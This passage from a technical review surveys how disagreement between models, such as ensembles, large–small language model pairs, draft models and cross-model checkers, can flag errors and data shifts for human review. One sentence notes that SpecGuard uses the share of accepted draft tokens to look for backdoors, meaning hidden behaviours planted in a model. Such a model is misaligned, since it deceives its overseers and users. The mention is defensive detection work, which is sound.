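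The table gives the share of truly harmful changes that each method detected, using batches of 10 or 50 cases:

| Method | Heart disease, 10 | Heart disease, 50 | CIFAR-10.1, 10 | CIFAR-10.1, 50 | Camelyon17, 10 | Camelyon17, 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 13% | 64% | 33% | 68% | 14% | 82% |
| Detectron | 24% | 82% | 37% | 83% | 97% | 96% |
| D3M | 38% | 69% | 40% | 74% | 89% | 99% |

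Training models to disagree made a very large difference on the tissue images and a modest one on CIFAR-10.1. D3M's results varied a lot between runs (69% plus or minus 33 for 50 heart patients), and its averages exclude runs where false alarms exceeded the target. D3M's main advantage over Detectron is convenience, because it detects about as much on small batches and usually less on larger ones.

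Camelyon17 is also a dataset where agreement-on-the-line did not hold, so it can be easy to detect that a model's accuracy has dropped on new data but hard to estimate by how much.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether D3M, which checks whole batches of data, ignores changes that don't hurt a model's performance. They used hospital records to predict which patients would die within 14 days. The patient data had drifted since 2017, but the model's performance had hardly dropped. Methods that measure how far the new data is from the old raised frequent alarms, while D3M stayed quiet. The researchers then trained a model only on patients aged 18 to 52 and mixed patients over 85 into the test data. Performance fell, and D3M detected the problem more often as the share of older patients grew.

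All these methods test a batch of cases as a whole. An alert is a reason to withdraw a model, retrain it or have people check more of its work, but someone still has to find out which patients got a wrong prediction.

### Unfamiliar inputs one at a time

For single inputs, the usual argument is that training forces an ensemble's members to agree on familiar data and leaves them free to differ elsewhere. In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) tested this on ten ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet. As expected, the members' predictions varied more on changed images than on familiar ones.

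The researchers then compared familiar and changed images on which the individual networks were equally unsure. The difference in disagreement shrank to at most a few percentage points and was often not statistically significant. Changed images made each network less sure on its own, and disagreement rose with that uncertainty. Once the individual networks' uncertainty was taken into account, disagreement provided almost no further information about whether an image was unfamiliar.

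Abe and colleagues also tested whether an ensemble does anything that one larger network can't. For each image, they measured how much an ensemble of four small networks improved on a single small network, and how much one wider network with about the same overall performance as the ensemble did. The two improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on familiar images and 0.76 on changed ones. So the images on which small networks disagree tend to be the ones a larger model would handle better. Disagreement is therefore useful for deciding which inputs to pass to a larger model, which is a different task from detecting unfamiliar inputs.

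The changed images still belonged to classes the networks had learned, so they were a milder test than showing letters to a network trained on digits. The ensemble members in the novelty test also shared a design and a training set, so the experiment doesn't cover models that different companies have trained on different data, which have more ways to differ.

Disagreement may also fade as models grow. Kirsch first describes why this must happen when each member of an ensemble is itself an ensemble. Adding networks to each member brings the members' averages closer to the same value, so the differences between them vanish. He trained 24 networks on CIFAR-10 and grouped them in various ways, from 24 single networks to two groups of 12. Larger groups disagreed less about photographs of house numbers, which none of the networks had trained on. Their disagreement also became slightly less useful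 for distinguishing those photographs from familiar ones.

Kirsch suggests that a single wide network behaves partly like an ensemble, averaging over many internal parts. In his ensembles of ten networks trained to read digits, disagreement fell as he made the networks wider, while accuracy stayed about the same. He also split one wide network into ten smaller ones that disagreed about as much as ten separately trained networks. These results fit his hypothesis but, as he says, don't prove it.

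Less disagreement doesn't always mean a worse signal. As the digit-reading networks got wider, their disagreement scores shrank, but the AUROC for telling digits from pictures of clothing went up slightly, so the scores still ranked the inputs well. However, a threshold chosen for small networks would flag too few cases from large ones.

### Hard, ambiguous and mislabelled images

More varied models give a better test of whether disagreement finds errors. *Predicting Multi-View Rashomon Representation* (2026) compares three differently trained image models, CLIP, DINOv2 and a vision transformer. For each of 10,000 photographs, it finds the 50 most similar training images according to each model and measures how much the lists overlap. All three models classified the photograph correctly 24.1% of the time when the average overlap was below 10%, and 68.3% of the time when it was 40% or more.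 The difference is large, but this measure favours photographs that the models represent in similar ways, because all three can be right only if they give the same answer.

Lee (2026), in *Consensus vs. Controversy*, ran 12 models of three broad designs on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. All 12 were right on 56.4% of the images and all 12 were wrong on 7.3%. On the remaining 36.3%, some models were right and others were wrong.

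Lee then compared the images with the most disagreement to those with the least. The models' confidence closely matched their accuracy on the images with the least disagreement, but they were overconfident on those with the most, especially when they gave their answer a probability above 80%. So at the same level of confidence, an answer is more likely to be wrong when other models disagree with it. The Arguing Machines experiment couldn't show whether a second network adds information beyond the first one's confidence. Lee's result suggests that it can, at least when the models differ in design.

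Disagreement was much less useful for finding the images that every model got wrong. *Consensus vs. Controversy* reports that at least one model was right on 89.7% of the most disputed images, so all 12 failed on the other 10.3%. All 12 failed on 7.3% of images overall, which makes failure by every model only about 40% more likely for a heavily disputed image than for an average one. Many of the images that no model could classify did not cause unusual disagreement.

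The results don't separate hard images from ambiguous ones. Lee thinks most disagreements reflect real ambiguity, such as classes that look alike. If a photograph contains a dog and a ball and is labeled "ball", some of the 12 models will probably answer "ball" and others "dog". But a difficult photograph of a single object could produce the same pattern, with a few models getting it right. A person would have to look at the photograph to tell whether it was difficult or ambiguous.

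Mislabelled images are different because the models tend to agree on them. Lee found 2,271 images, or 4.5% of the dataset, where at least 80% of the models gave the same answer with an average confidence of at least 60%, but the label was different. Relatively few of these were among the most disputed images. They are only candidates for mislabelling, since some contain several objects and in others the models may share a mistake. Someone looking for bad labels should therefore start with images where the models agree with each other but not with the label. After deployment there is no label to compare with, so such an image looks like any other on which the models agree.

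Arguing Machines used the same 50,000 images, so in some of the shared errors it reports, both networks were probably right and the label was wrong. The true number of shared errors may therefore have been lower.

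## Contrasting a large language model with a small one

Ensembles usually combine networks of the same size, so there is no reason to trust one member over another. Language models, however, often come in families that share a design and training text but differ greatly in size, and researchers have found several uses for the difference between a large member and a small one. The best known is contrastive decoding, which uses the small model to improve the large one's text. Its results show that the difference carries information, but the method wasn't developed to find errors.

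### Choosing the next word

A language model writes one token at a time. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, tends to get stuck in loops. Sampling tokens at random according to their probabilities avoids the loops, but the text drifts off topic. Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, started from the observation that small models have these faults to a greater degree than large ones. They therefore score each candidate token by

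log p(large) − log p(small)

and prefer the highest score. This score is called the contrast here. Only tokens to which the large model gives at least a fraction α of its top probability are eligible, and Li and colleagues set α to 0.1.

Suppose the two models give these probabilities to three tokens, with the rest spread thinly over other tokens:

| Next token | Large model | Small model | Ratio | Contrast |
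|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.20 | 3 | 1.10 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.86 | −0.15 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.01 | 5 | 1.61 |

C has the highest contrast, although the large model gives it a low probability. The cut-off is 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.06, which rules out C, so A is chosen.

Greedy decoding would have chosen A as well. The two methods differ when the large model's most probable token is also a mistake that the small model tends to make. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the large model gave high probability to "Hawaii" and "Honolulu", which had already appeared in the text. Contrastive decoding chose the correct continuation, "1961", which had a probability of only 0.1.

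The cut-off is essential. In the same example, the nonsense token "NetMessage" had a probability of three in a billion under the large model and a far lower one under the small model, which gave it the highest contrast of any token. When Li and colleagues removed the cut-off, a score for similarity to human writing fell from 0.92 to 0.01.

The cutoff also protects some easy tokens. After "unic", both models give "orn" a probability of about 99%, so its contrast is almost zero and many bad continuations score higher. But the large model gives none of them even a tenth of that probability, so "orn" is the only eligible token. With α at 0.1, this protection is certain only when the large model gives a token more than about 91%. Below that, another token may also be eligible and can beat one that both models correctly favour.

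The method assumes that the large model's differences from the small one are improvements. The formula doesn't check either model's predictions against the facts.

### What improved and what got worse

Li and colleagues paired GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) with the smallest GPT-2, and OPT-13B with a version about a hundredth of its size. The models continued news stories, Wikipedia articles and fiction from the first 32 words. Human judges preferred contrastive decoding for coherence 2.6 times as often as nucleus sampling, a standard method that samples only from the more probable tokens. The ratio was 1.4 for fluency, though the judges slightly preferred nucleus sampling for GPT-2 XL's fiction. In summarisation, subtracting a small summariser gave worse summaries than subtracting nothing.

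O'Brien and Lewis (2023), in *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tried a gentler version on reasoning. They kept the large model's own log-probability and added β times the contrast, usually with β at 0.5. In the example above, this multiplies each token's probability by the square root of its ratio, giving 1.04 for A, 0.28 for B and 0.11 for C, so C would lose even without the cut-off. The large model was LLaMA-65B and the small one had 1.5 billion parameters. These are the percentages of correct answers:

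| Test | Large model alone | With contrast |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 51.0 | 56.8 |
| AQuA (algebra) | 33.3 | 36.9 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible ending) | 84.2 | 87.4 |
| StrategyQA (multi-step general knowledge) | 69.5 | 71.5 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 63.5 | 63.4 |
| MATH (competition maths) | 10.6 | 10.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | 77.5 | 77.1 |
| SVAMP (short maths problems) | 69.1 | 67.8 |
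| OpenBookQA (science facts) | 60.0 | 57.8 |
| TriviaQA | 72.2 | 69.9 |

The gains depend heavily on the task. MATH was probably too hard for the large model, so contrast had little skill to amplify. Scores fell on both tests of factual recall. O'Brien and Lewis checked a sample of the TriviaQA answers marked wrong and found that about half were right, but correcting for this left a drop of about the same size. Even on GSM8K, contrast helped consistently only when the models wrote out their reasoning. In 100 solutions that the researchers read, contrast increased arithmetic slips from four to eight but slightly reduced missed steps and misunderstandings.

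The choice of small model matters as much as the task. A fully trained 7-billion-parameter model lowered the GSM8K score to 49.9%, but the same model from a tenth of the way through its training raised it to 57.0%. The small model therefore has to be weak enough, whatever its size, but it can also be too weak. Li and colleagues tried a model that predicts each word from the two before it, and the resulting text was poor because that model's mistakes had little in common with the large model's.

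### Why obvious answers can lose

Chang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining and Improving Contrastive Decoding*, explain these results by treating the method as extrapolation. If a token's raw score rises between the small model and the large one, it would presumably rise further in a still larger model. They prove that if raw scores change in a straight line with the logarithm of model size, contrastive decoding gives the scores of a bigger, imaginary model, apart from a constant scaling factor. In O'Brien and Lewis's version, the size of that model is

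size of large × (size of large / size of small)^β

For models with 65 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, β = 0.5 gives an extrapolated size of about 430 billion parameters, and β = 1 gives about 2.8 trillion. GSM8K accuracy fell to 44.6% at β = 1, as expected if the straight line doesn't hold that far. The theorem doesn't cover Li and colleagues' original formula, which is the limit as β grows without bound.

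Extrapolation is also why the two models should come from the same family. If they were trained on different texts, the contrast would include differences in training data as well as in ability. For example, a small model that mentions one politician unusually often would push the combined output towards that politician's rival.

The straight line causes the weakness that Chang and colleagues call "obvious blindness". In their example, the clues in a question point to bees. Both models give that answer a high probability, but only the large one gives much probability to "invertebrates". Suppose the large model gives 0.50 to bees and 0.10 to invertebrates, and the small one gives 0.40 and 0.005. The ratio of the large model's probability to the small one's is then 1.25 for bees and 20 for invertebrates. Invertebrates clears the cut-off of 0.05 and has the higher ratio, so the original formula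 picks it, even though the large model gives bees five times the probability. At β = 0.5 bees would still score higher, by 0.56 to 0.45, but at β = 1 invertebrates would.

Chang and colleagues' remedy is to fit a curve to the probabilities from several sizes of model, so that an answer with a high probability in small models can also have one in the imaginary model. They tested it on science questions, measuring perplexity, which is lower when a model gives the right answer more probability. When the prompt included the relevant facts, perplexity was 5.02 with the curve and 5.69 with ordinary contrastive decoding. Without the facts, the two were almost equal, at 7.77 and 7.74. The facts make a question easy, so this is good evidence that contrastive decoding is at a disadvantage on easy questions. The same problem may explain the losses on TriviaQA, since the small model will often get famous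 facts right too, but nobody checked that directly.

### Contrast needs models that err alike

*EpiCoDe* (Tao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) works out when subtraction reduces errors. Suppose the random errors in the large model's raw scores have a spread of 1, and those in the small model's have a spread of 1.5. With β at 0.5, the combined error is 1.5 times the large model's error minus 0.5 times the small model's. If the two errors always rise and fall together, the spread falls from the large model's 1 to 1.5 − 0.75 = 0.75. If they are independent, it rises to √(1.5² + 0.75²), or about 1.68.

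A flag that compares the two models' answers needs the reverse, because it can't detect shared errors. A pair that suits contrastive decoding may therefore be a poor choice for review. (A flag based on probabilities could escape this in theory. If the small model's errors were always exactly 1.5 times the large model's, the contrast would be proportional to the error. Real models are not so regular.)

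In their own tests, Tao and colleagues compared versions of models fine-tuned on small datasets. For two of the models, contrastive decoding by itself raised accuracy on law and logic questions by 0.5 to 1.2 percentage points and lowered it slightly on maths.

A related method has performed poorly in models that answer questions about images. Its "weak model" is the same model given a worse input, such as a noisy picture, and the contrast is meant to stop the model from describing objects that aren't there. Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, tested whether the contrast could identify errors. They took questions to which a model had answered "yes, the object is present" and ranked them by how strongly the contrast pushed against that answer. The AUROC for identifying the wrong answers was 0.52,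 0.64 and 0.69 for three versions of the method.

The version with 0.69 pushed both right and wrong answers towards "yes", but pushed the wrong ones less. Most of the improvement earlier work reported for image captions came from the cut-off, which makes sampling behave more like greedy decoding. When one model wrote captions, its score for invented objects (lower is better) was 57.2 with the noisy-picture version, 51.4 with random noise in place of the contrast, and 50.0 with plain greedy decoding.

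This doesn't overturn O'Brien and Lewis's results, because they compared against greedy decoding. Bendre and colleagues also found that the weak version still encoded whether the object was present almost as well as the normal one, so subtraction cancelled most of that information. A much smaller model would encode less of it, so more would remain after subtraction.

Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *How Contrastive Decoding Enhances Large Audio Language Models* that, in models that answer questions about sound, contrastive decoding reliably fixed errors where the model was guessing or wrongly claimed that there was no audio. It was relatively poor at fixing faulty reasoning and confident false statements, and confident errors are the ones reviewers most need help catching.

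### From choosing words to raising doubts

Contrastive decoding treats the gap between the large and small models as evidence for the large model, so its success does not show that the same gap is a good reason to doubt an output and flag it for human review.

In the worked example, the large model's first choice is A and the small model's is B. Contrastive decoding outputs A because of its threefold advantage. A flagging system would have someone check A because the models' first choices differ. Both policies can be sensible if A is right more often than B but still wrong fairly often. Li and colleagues, like O'Brien and Lewis, measured whether using the contrast to change the output improved the text or the accuracy. Neither group counted how many of the large model's high-contrast answers were wrong.

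Li and colleagues report an average contrast per token of 0.21 for repetitive text, 0.62 for human writing, and 0.59 for text sampled from the model. These averages suggest that the contrast separates repetition from normal prose but barely distinguishes human writing from sampled text, which is the kind that drifts off topic. Because the repetitive text scored lowest, a flag for large differences would have missed it.

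Another difficulty is that most tokens show little contrast between the two models. In *Decoupled Contrastive Decoding via Expert-Aligned Drafting*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) measured this contrast for pairs of Llama 3 and Qwen3 models on maths and exam questions. At 81.1% of positions, the two models' probabilities for the token that contrastive decoding ranked first differed by a factor of less than 2.7. Averaging over a long answer could easily hide one serious disagreement.

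### What a small model could have known

In *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) used the gap between a large and a small model to sort the small model's uncertainty into epistemic, which comes from missing knowledge, and aleatoric, which is inherent in the text. A small model may be uncertain how to continue "Vänern is the largest lake in" because it hasn't learned that the answer is Sweden. It may be equally uncertain how to continue "Vänern is" because the sentence could go many ways. Its probabilities can look much the same in both cases, but a large model should be confident about the first and uncertain about the second.

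The researchers ran LLaMA models on Wikipedia articles written after the models' training data ended. They selected tokens where the small model's entropy was between 2 and 3 bits, about the uncertainty of a choice among four to eight equally likely options. If the large model's entropy was close to zero, they labelled the uncertainty epistemic. If it was also between 2 and 3 bits, they labelled it aleatoric. They left out the cases in between.

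They then trained a simple linear classifier to predict the label from the small model's internal activations, so that the large model would no longer be needed. With a small model of 7 billion parameters and a large one of 30 billion, the classifier's AUROC was 0.94, while the small model's entropy alone was hardly better than guessing. Without further training, the classifier reached 0.88 on a question-and-answer forum, 0.82 on computer code and 0.79 on multilingual parliamentary debates. Including the in-between cases lowered accuracy from about 85% to 75% when the large model had 65 billion parameters.

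A small model therefore contains a good deal of information about whether a larger one would be confident. Reviewers could use this information to help decide which uncertain outputs to pass to a stronger model or a person, and which are uncertain only because several continuations are acceptable.

The contrast between the two models doesn't show which outputs are wrong. The labels record the large model's confidence, so its confident errors count as knowledge, and anything neither model knows counts as unknowable. Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge that the large model's own ignorance adds noise to the labels. The experiment also excludes the small model's confident errors, because it starts from tokens on which that model is unsure.

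### Speculative decoding

Measuring the contrast requires running a second model at every token. O'Brien and Lewis estimate that their small model added about 3% to the computation. Many systems already run a small model beside the large one for speculative decoding, in which the small draft model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. This is faster than having the large model generate them one by one.

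The system checks the proposed tokens in order. If the large model gives a token probability p and the draft model gave it q, the system accepts the token with probability p/q, or always if p is larger than q. At the first rejection, it discards the remaining proposals and draws a replacement from the tokens that have a higher probability under the large model than under the draft model, with chances proportional to the difference. *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (2022) proves that the resulting text has exactly the same probability distribution as text generated by the large model alone.

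In the worked example, all the remaining tokens can be treated as one token, D, with probability 0.05 under the large model and 0.44 under the small one. The system always accepts A and C, accepts B 86% of the time and accepts D 11% of the time. Its overall acceptance rate is the sum of the smaller of the two probabilities for each token, 0.20 + 0.30 + 0.01 + 0.05 = 56%. After a rejection, it chooses A ten times as often as C. Accepted proposals therefore contribute 0.20 to A's total probability and replacements contribute 0.40, which add up to the large model's 0.60.

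*TVP* (2026) notes that the acceptance probability is one minus the total variation distance. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities, here 0.44. Ordinary speculative decoding therefore already produces a token-level measure of disagreement, and recording it takes only a counter. *SpecGuard* (2026) uses the share of accepted tokens to look for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours planted in a model.

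It is less clear that rejections indicate errors. *Acceptance Dynamics Across Cognitive Domains in Speculative Decoding* (Abdellatif, 2026) covers 99,768 proposed tokens from code, maths, logic and chat. Acceptance correlated only weakly with the entropy of the predictions (between −0.15 and −0.20), and chat had both the highest entropy and the highest acceptance rate. A single threshold for all tasks would therefore flag some kinds of work more than others, whether or not they contained more mistakes.

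The large model can also accept a token that leads to an error. *Entropy-Aware Token Rejection for Improving Speculative Decoding* (2025) describes "uncertain agreement", in which both models are unsure but favour the same few tokens. In its chemistry example, the models agree on the word "an", which leads to the wrong answer "an alcohol" instead of "a diol". The proposed method rejects such tokens and draws again from the large model, and it often outperforms the large model alone. As with ensembles, a flag based only on disagreement would miss cases where both models are unsure but agree.

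*How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?* (Grotov and Malykh, 2026) reports the best direct test of a draft model as an error detector. It used a model with 4 billion parameters to check Qwen3-Coder, a coding agent with 480 billion. The small model read the agent's reasoning and proposed action without generating any text, and the software recorded the probability it assigned to each token. (Research on confident errors uses a similar score, cross-model perplexity.) A simple classifier, trained on past successes and failures, used these records to predict whether the action would run without an error.

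On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, the AUROC was 0.61 with the checker as released, only slightly better than the 0.57 from asking the agent how confident it was. Training the checker on thousands of the agent's past runs raised the AUROC to 0.77. The agent's own token probabilities did better still, at 0.82, so the checker is mainly useful when the agent's developer doesn't reveal those probabilities.

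Grotov and Malykh then used the prediction to block risky actions and make the agent plan again. In a single run, this cut the share of actions that failed from 21% to 15%, but it also cut the share of problems solved from 49% to 44%. The system blocked 72% of the actions that would have failed and, if its false-alarm rate refers to working actions, 14% of those that would have succeeded. In that case, about 58% of the blocked actions would have failed. That might be precise enough for flagging actions to a human reviewer, although code can run without an error and still do the wrong thing.

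## Finding confident errors with a second language model

A simpler check than using a second model is to ask the first one the same question several times. A model that is guessing tends to change its answer between attempts, so varied answers are a reason for doubt. This method, known as self-consistency, can't catch an error that the model repeats every time.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how common such errors are in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. They sampled 15 extra answers to each question and called an error self-consistent if all 15 had the same meaning as the original wrong answer. The larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than the smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. So as models grow, repeating the question catches a smaller share of their remaining errors.

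Semantic entropy is a standard measure of how much a model's sampled answers vary in meaning. Its AUROC for telling wrong answers from right ones was 0.82 to 0.92 on inconsistent errors and 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones. The second range is low partly because the researchers selected self-consistent errors for their lack of variation, but a reviewer who relied on semantic entropy would still miss these errors.

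Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, reports a similar problem with GPT-4.1, a model from 2025. It answered graduate-level science questions from the GPQA test 50 times each. When at least 80% of its answers to a question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. (A few of the questions may have a wrong answer key, so the true figure could be somewhat lower.)

A second model helps find confident errors if it doesn't make the same ones. Tan and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. But Ding found much more overlap between GPT-4.1 and Claude models on the science questions.

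### Reading the answer once

Gorbett and Jana's method requires very little computation from the checker. The primary model answers a question, choosing the most probable token at each step. Software then runs the checker once over the question and answer together, without generating any new text. It converts the checker's token probabilities at each position in the answer into two scores.

Cross-model perplexity measures the checker's surprise at the tokens the primary model chose. If the answer has T tokens and the checker gives the t-th one a probability of p_t, given the question and the earlier tokens, then

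cross-model perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ log p_t)

A score of 1 means the checker assigned every token a probability of 100%, while a score of 50 means the geometric mean of the probabilities it assigned was 2%.

Cross-model entropy measures how unsure the checker is at the same positions, whichever tokens the primary model chose. If p_t(v) is the probability of token v at position t, then

cross-model entropy = −(1/T) Σ_t Σ_v p_t(v) log p_t(v)

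In the question about the Second World War, the primary model answered 1942 instead of 1941. If a year is a single token, three possible checkers would give these scores:

| Checker's probabilities | Perplexity | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 97% for 1941, 2% for 1942, 1% for 1940 | 50 | 0.22 bits |
| 2% for each of 50 years | 50 | 5.64 bits |
| 97% for 1942, 2% for 1941, 1% for 1940 | 1.03 | 0.22 bits |

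Perplexity is the same for a checker that puts most of its probability on the correct year, 1941, as for one that spreads its probability across many years. Entropy is high for the second checker but low for the first, even though the first contradicts the primary model. Entropy at the first token can't depend on the primary model's answer, because the checker hasn't processed any of that answer yet. For a one-token answer, cross-model entropy therefore measures only the checker's uncertainty about the question.

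Both scores are low for the checker that also favors the wrong answer, 1942. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) studies this kind of shared error.

### Where surprise works and where it doesn't

Gorbett and Jana tested seven open models from five families, with between 270 million and 8 billion parameters. They formed 14 or 15 pairs for each dataset and used up to 2,000 questions from each. The checker was always at least as accurate as the primary model, so the experiment doesn't cover weaker checkers. The tests were MMLU, GSM8K and TriviaQA, and the models answered the TriviaQA questions both with and without a passage of relevant text. These are the mean AUROCs for detecting the primary model's errors:

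| Dataset | Primary's own entropy | Primary's own perplexity | Cross-model perplexity | Cross-model entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.595 | 0.607 | 0.727 | 0.625 |
| TriviaQA with passage | 0.732 | 0.658 | 0.656 | 0.743 |
| TriviaQA without passage | 0.779 | 0.687 | 0.750 | 0.738 |
| GSM8K | 0.584 | 0.533 | 0.623 | 0.621 |

On MMLU, cross-model perplexity beat the primary model's own entropy for 12 of the 15 pairs. The largest gain came when Qwen-7B checked OLMo-7B. OLMo's own entropy did little better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.503, while Qwen's perplexity reached 0.896. For another pair, Gorbett and Jana sorted the answers by cross-model perplexity and found that the primary model's accuracy differed by 74 percentage points between the fifth with the lowest perplexity and the fifth with the highest. The difference was 23 points when they sorted by the primary model's own entropy.

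The advantage disappeared on TriviaQA without a passage, where the primary model's own entropy was the best of the four signals. Entropy is often high when these models are asked for facts they haven't learned, so a second model adds less. If the primary model's probabilities are available, they are worth testing before adding a second model.

On tasks that included a passage, cross-model perplexity was sometimes worse than guessing. When Qwen-7B checked Mistral-7B, cross-model perplexity had an AUROC of 0.42, compared with 0.85 for Mistral's own entropy. Gorbett and Jana attribute failures like this to a checker that has the same gaps in knowledge as the primary model or is hardly more accurate than it.

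Wording can also give a correct answer a high perplexity. Suppose the checker gives a high probability to "Thames" as the first word, but the primary model writes "The River Thames", which is also correct. If the checker gives those three words probabilities of 0.02, 0.3 and 0.95, the perplexity is about 5.6. When Qwen-7B checked Llama-3-8B on TriviaQA, perplexity averaged 97 even on questions that both models answered correctly. A few extreme values can inflate an average, but this one still shows that a correct answer can have very high perplexity. Cross-model entropy is less sensitive to wording because it doesn't score the chosen words. When Qwen-7B checked OLMo-7B on TriviaQA with a passage, entropy had an AUROC of 0.84 and perplexity only 0.47.

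### Letting the checker answer for itself

A more obvious method is to have the checker answer the question and see whether the two answers match. Gorbett and Jana compared this with their own scores and two other methods, using only pairs in which the checker was more than 5 percentage points more accurate than the primary model:

| Method | MMLU | TriviaQA with passage | TriviaQA without passage | GSM8K |
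|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the checker if the answer is correct | 0.518 | 0.510 | 0.526 | 0.603 |
| Cross-model entropy | 0.628 | 0.759 | 0.737 | 0.621 |
| Cross-model perplexity | 0.749 | 0.679 | 0.761 | 0.623 |
| Compare the two models' answers | 0.756 | 0.782 | 0.789 | 0.898 |
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 0.611 | 0.747 | 0.804 | 0.728 |

Comparing answers beat cross-model perplexity on every dataset. On MMLU it was only slightly better, but it needed about the same amount of compute because the checker only has to produce one token. Perplexity's one practical advantage on MMLU is its graded score, which lets a team set the threshold to fit the number of answers it can review, whereas a yes-or-no comparison flags every answer that differs.

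On GSM8K, the gap between 0.898 and 0.623 is very large, but the better method has a real cost. The checker must write out a full solution of up to 256 tokens, one at a time, for every problem. (The average for perplexity also includes four pairs whose primary model solved only 5% of the problems. Without them it would be about 0.66.)

Averaging over a long solution may be part of the trouble. If the checker gives every token in a 200-token solution a probability of 0.9, the perplexity is 1.11. If it gives one wrong digit a probability of 0.01 instead, the perplexity rises only to 1.14. But on the eight pairs where Gorbett and Jana tried scoring just the final number, the AUROC was lower, at 0.618 compared with 0.663 for the whole solution. A likely reason is that the checker reads the working first, and after a faulty step, the wrong number that follows is no longer surprising. A checker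 that solves the problem from scratch avoids this because it never sees the faulty step.

Asking the checker directly whether the answer was correct hardly worked, and in a separate run on eight GSM8K pairs it did slightly worse than guessing. All these checkers were small, so these results aren't good evidence about larger models used as judges.

With labelled examples, a single pass through the checker can provide more information. Tan and colleagues ran the primary model's answer through the checker and trained a small classifier on the checker's internal activations. They combined its score with that of a similar classifier trained on the primary model's activations. They trained on one set of questions and tested on another, and considered only self-consistent errors. Adding the checker raised the AUROC from about 0.75 to 0.83, averaged over four primary models and two datasets. The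 method requires the activations of both models, which companies that sell access to closed models don't usually provide.

### Comparing several models' answers

*Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the text of the answers. The method samples several answers from the primary model and several from each of a group of other models. An embedding model turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and comparing two lists shows how similar the answers are.

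Let S_self be the average similarity between the primary model's own answers, and S_other the average similarity between its answers and those of the other models. The three scores are:

self-inconsistency = 1 − S_self

epistemic uncertainty = S_self − S_other

total uncertainty = 1 − S_other

Hamidieh and colleagues call self-inconsistency "aleatoric uncertainty" and define total uncertainty as the sum of the other two scores. S_self cancels out in that sum, so total uncertainty is simply how much the primary model's answers differ from everyone else's. These made-up numbers show how the scores behave:

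| Primary model's behaviour | S_self | S_other | Self-inconsistency | Epistemic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats an answer the others also give | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Repeats an answer the others don't give | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Keeps changing its answer | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |

The epistemic score is high when a model is confident in an answer that other models don't give. It is zero when the model keeps changing its answer, so it misses ordinary guessing, which total uncertainty detects.

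The main experiment used five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Gemma, Granite, Llama, Mistral and Qwen) on ten tasks. Seven tasks were question answering, and the other three were GSM8K, translation from German and summarising news. For a fair comparison, each measure used ten answers, all from one model for self-inconsistency and two from each of the five models for total uncertainty. A larger Llama model judged which answers were correct.

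Hamidieh and colleagues then took the most self-consistent 5% of answers, which a self-consistency check would be least likely to flag. The wrong answers in this group had significantly higher epistemic uncertainty than the right ones. The difference faded as the primary model became less consistent. This is direct evidence that other models can expose confident errors, but the researchers don't give the precision or recall of flagging answers in this group, so it's unclear how many false alarms a reviewer would face.

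The mean AUROCs over all answers, for seven of the ten tasks, were:

| Task | Self-inconsistency | Epistemic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA (questions in a conversation) | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| HotpotQA (questions that combine facts) | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Translation | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| TriviaQA | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| GSM8K | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
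| XSum (summaries) | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.71 |

Total uncertainty had the best average on every task, while the epistemic score alone often performed little differently from guessing. The same was true of two larger commercial models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. For GPT-4o, total uncertainty had an AUROC of 0.70, compared with 0.59 for self-inconsistency. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the figures were 0.58 and 0.53, so most of its errors remained hard to find.

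Some of the largest gains depend on very few errors, because the researchers used only 100 prompts per dataset. The five models got 93% to 97% of the CoQA questions right, so each model's AUROC depends on three to seven wrong answers. The translation results depend on three to nine. When the researchers checked the judge by hand on two other datasets, it disagreed with them on just under 6% of answers. A similar rate on CoQA could easily change the result. The HotpotQA result is more reliable, with at least 29 errors per model, and its gain was the largest.

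Even with more samples from the primary model, self-inconsistency performed worse than total uncertainty. In a test on TriviaQA, self-inconsistency calculated from 20 answers had an average AUROC of 0.77, while total uncertainty reached 0.89 using one answer from each of five models. Using several models takes longer, mainly because of the time needed to load them. On a single graphics processor, ten answers per question from one model took 244 seconds, and two from each of five models took 392. With five processors running in parallel, the five-model time fell to about 78 seconds.

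### When several answers are right

The method works best when two models give the same answer if both are right and different answers if both are wrong. When a question has only one right answer, models that get it right will agree, which reduces false alarms. Models that get it wrong will probably make different mistakes, which reduces the number of errors they share.

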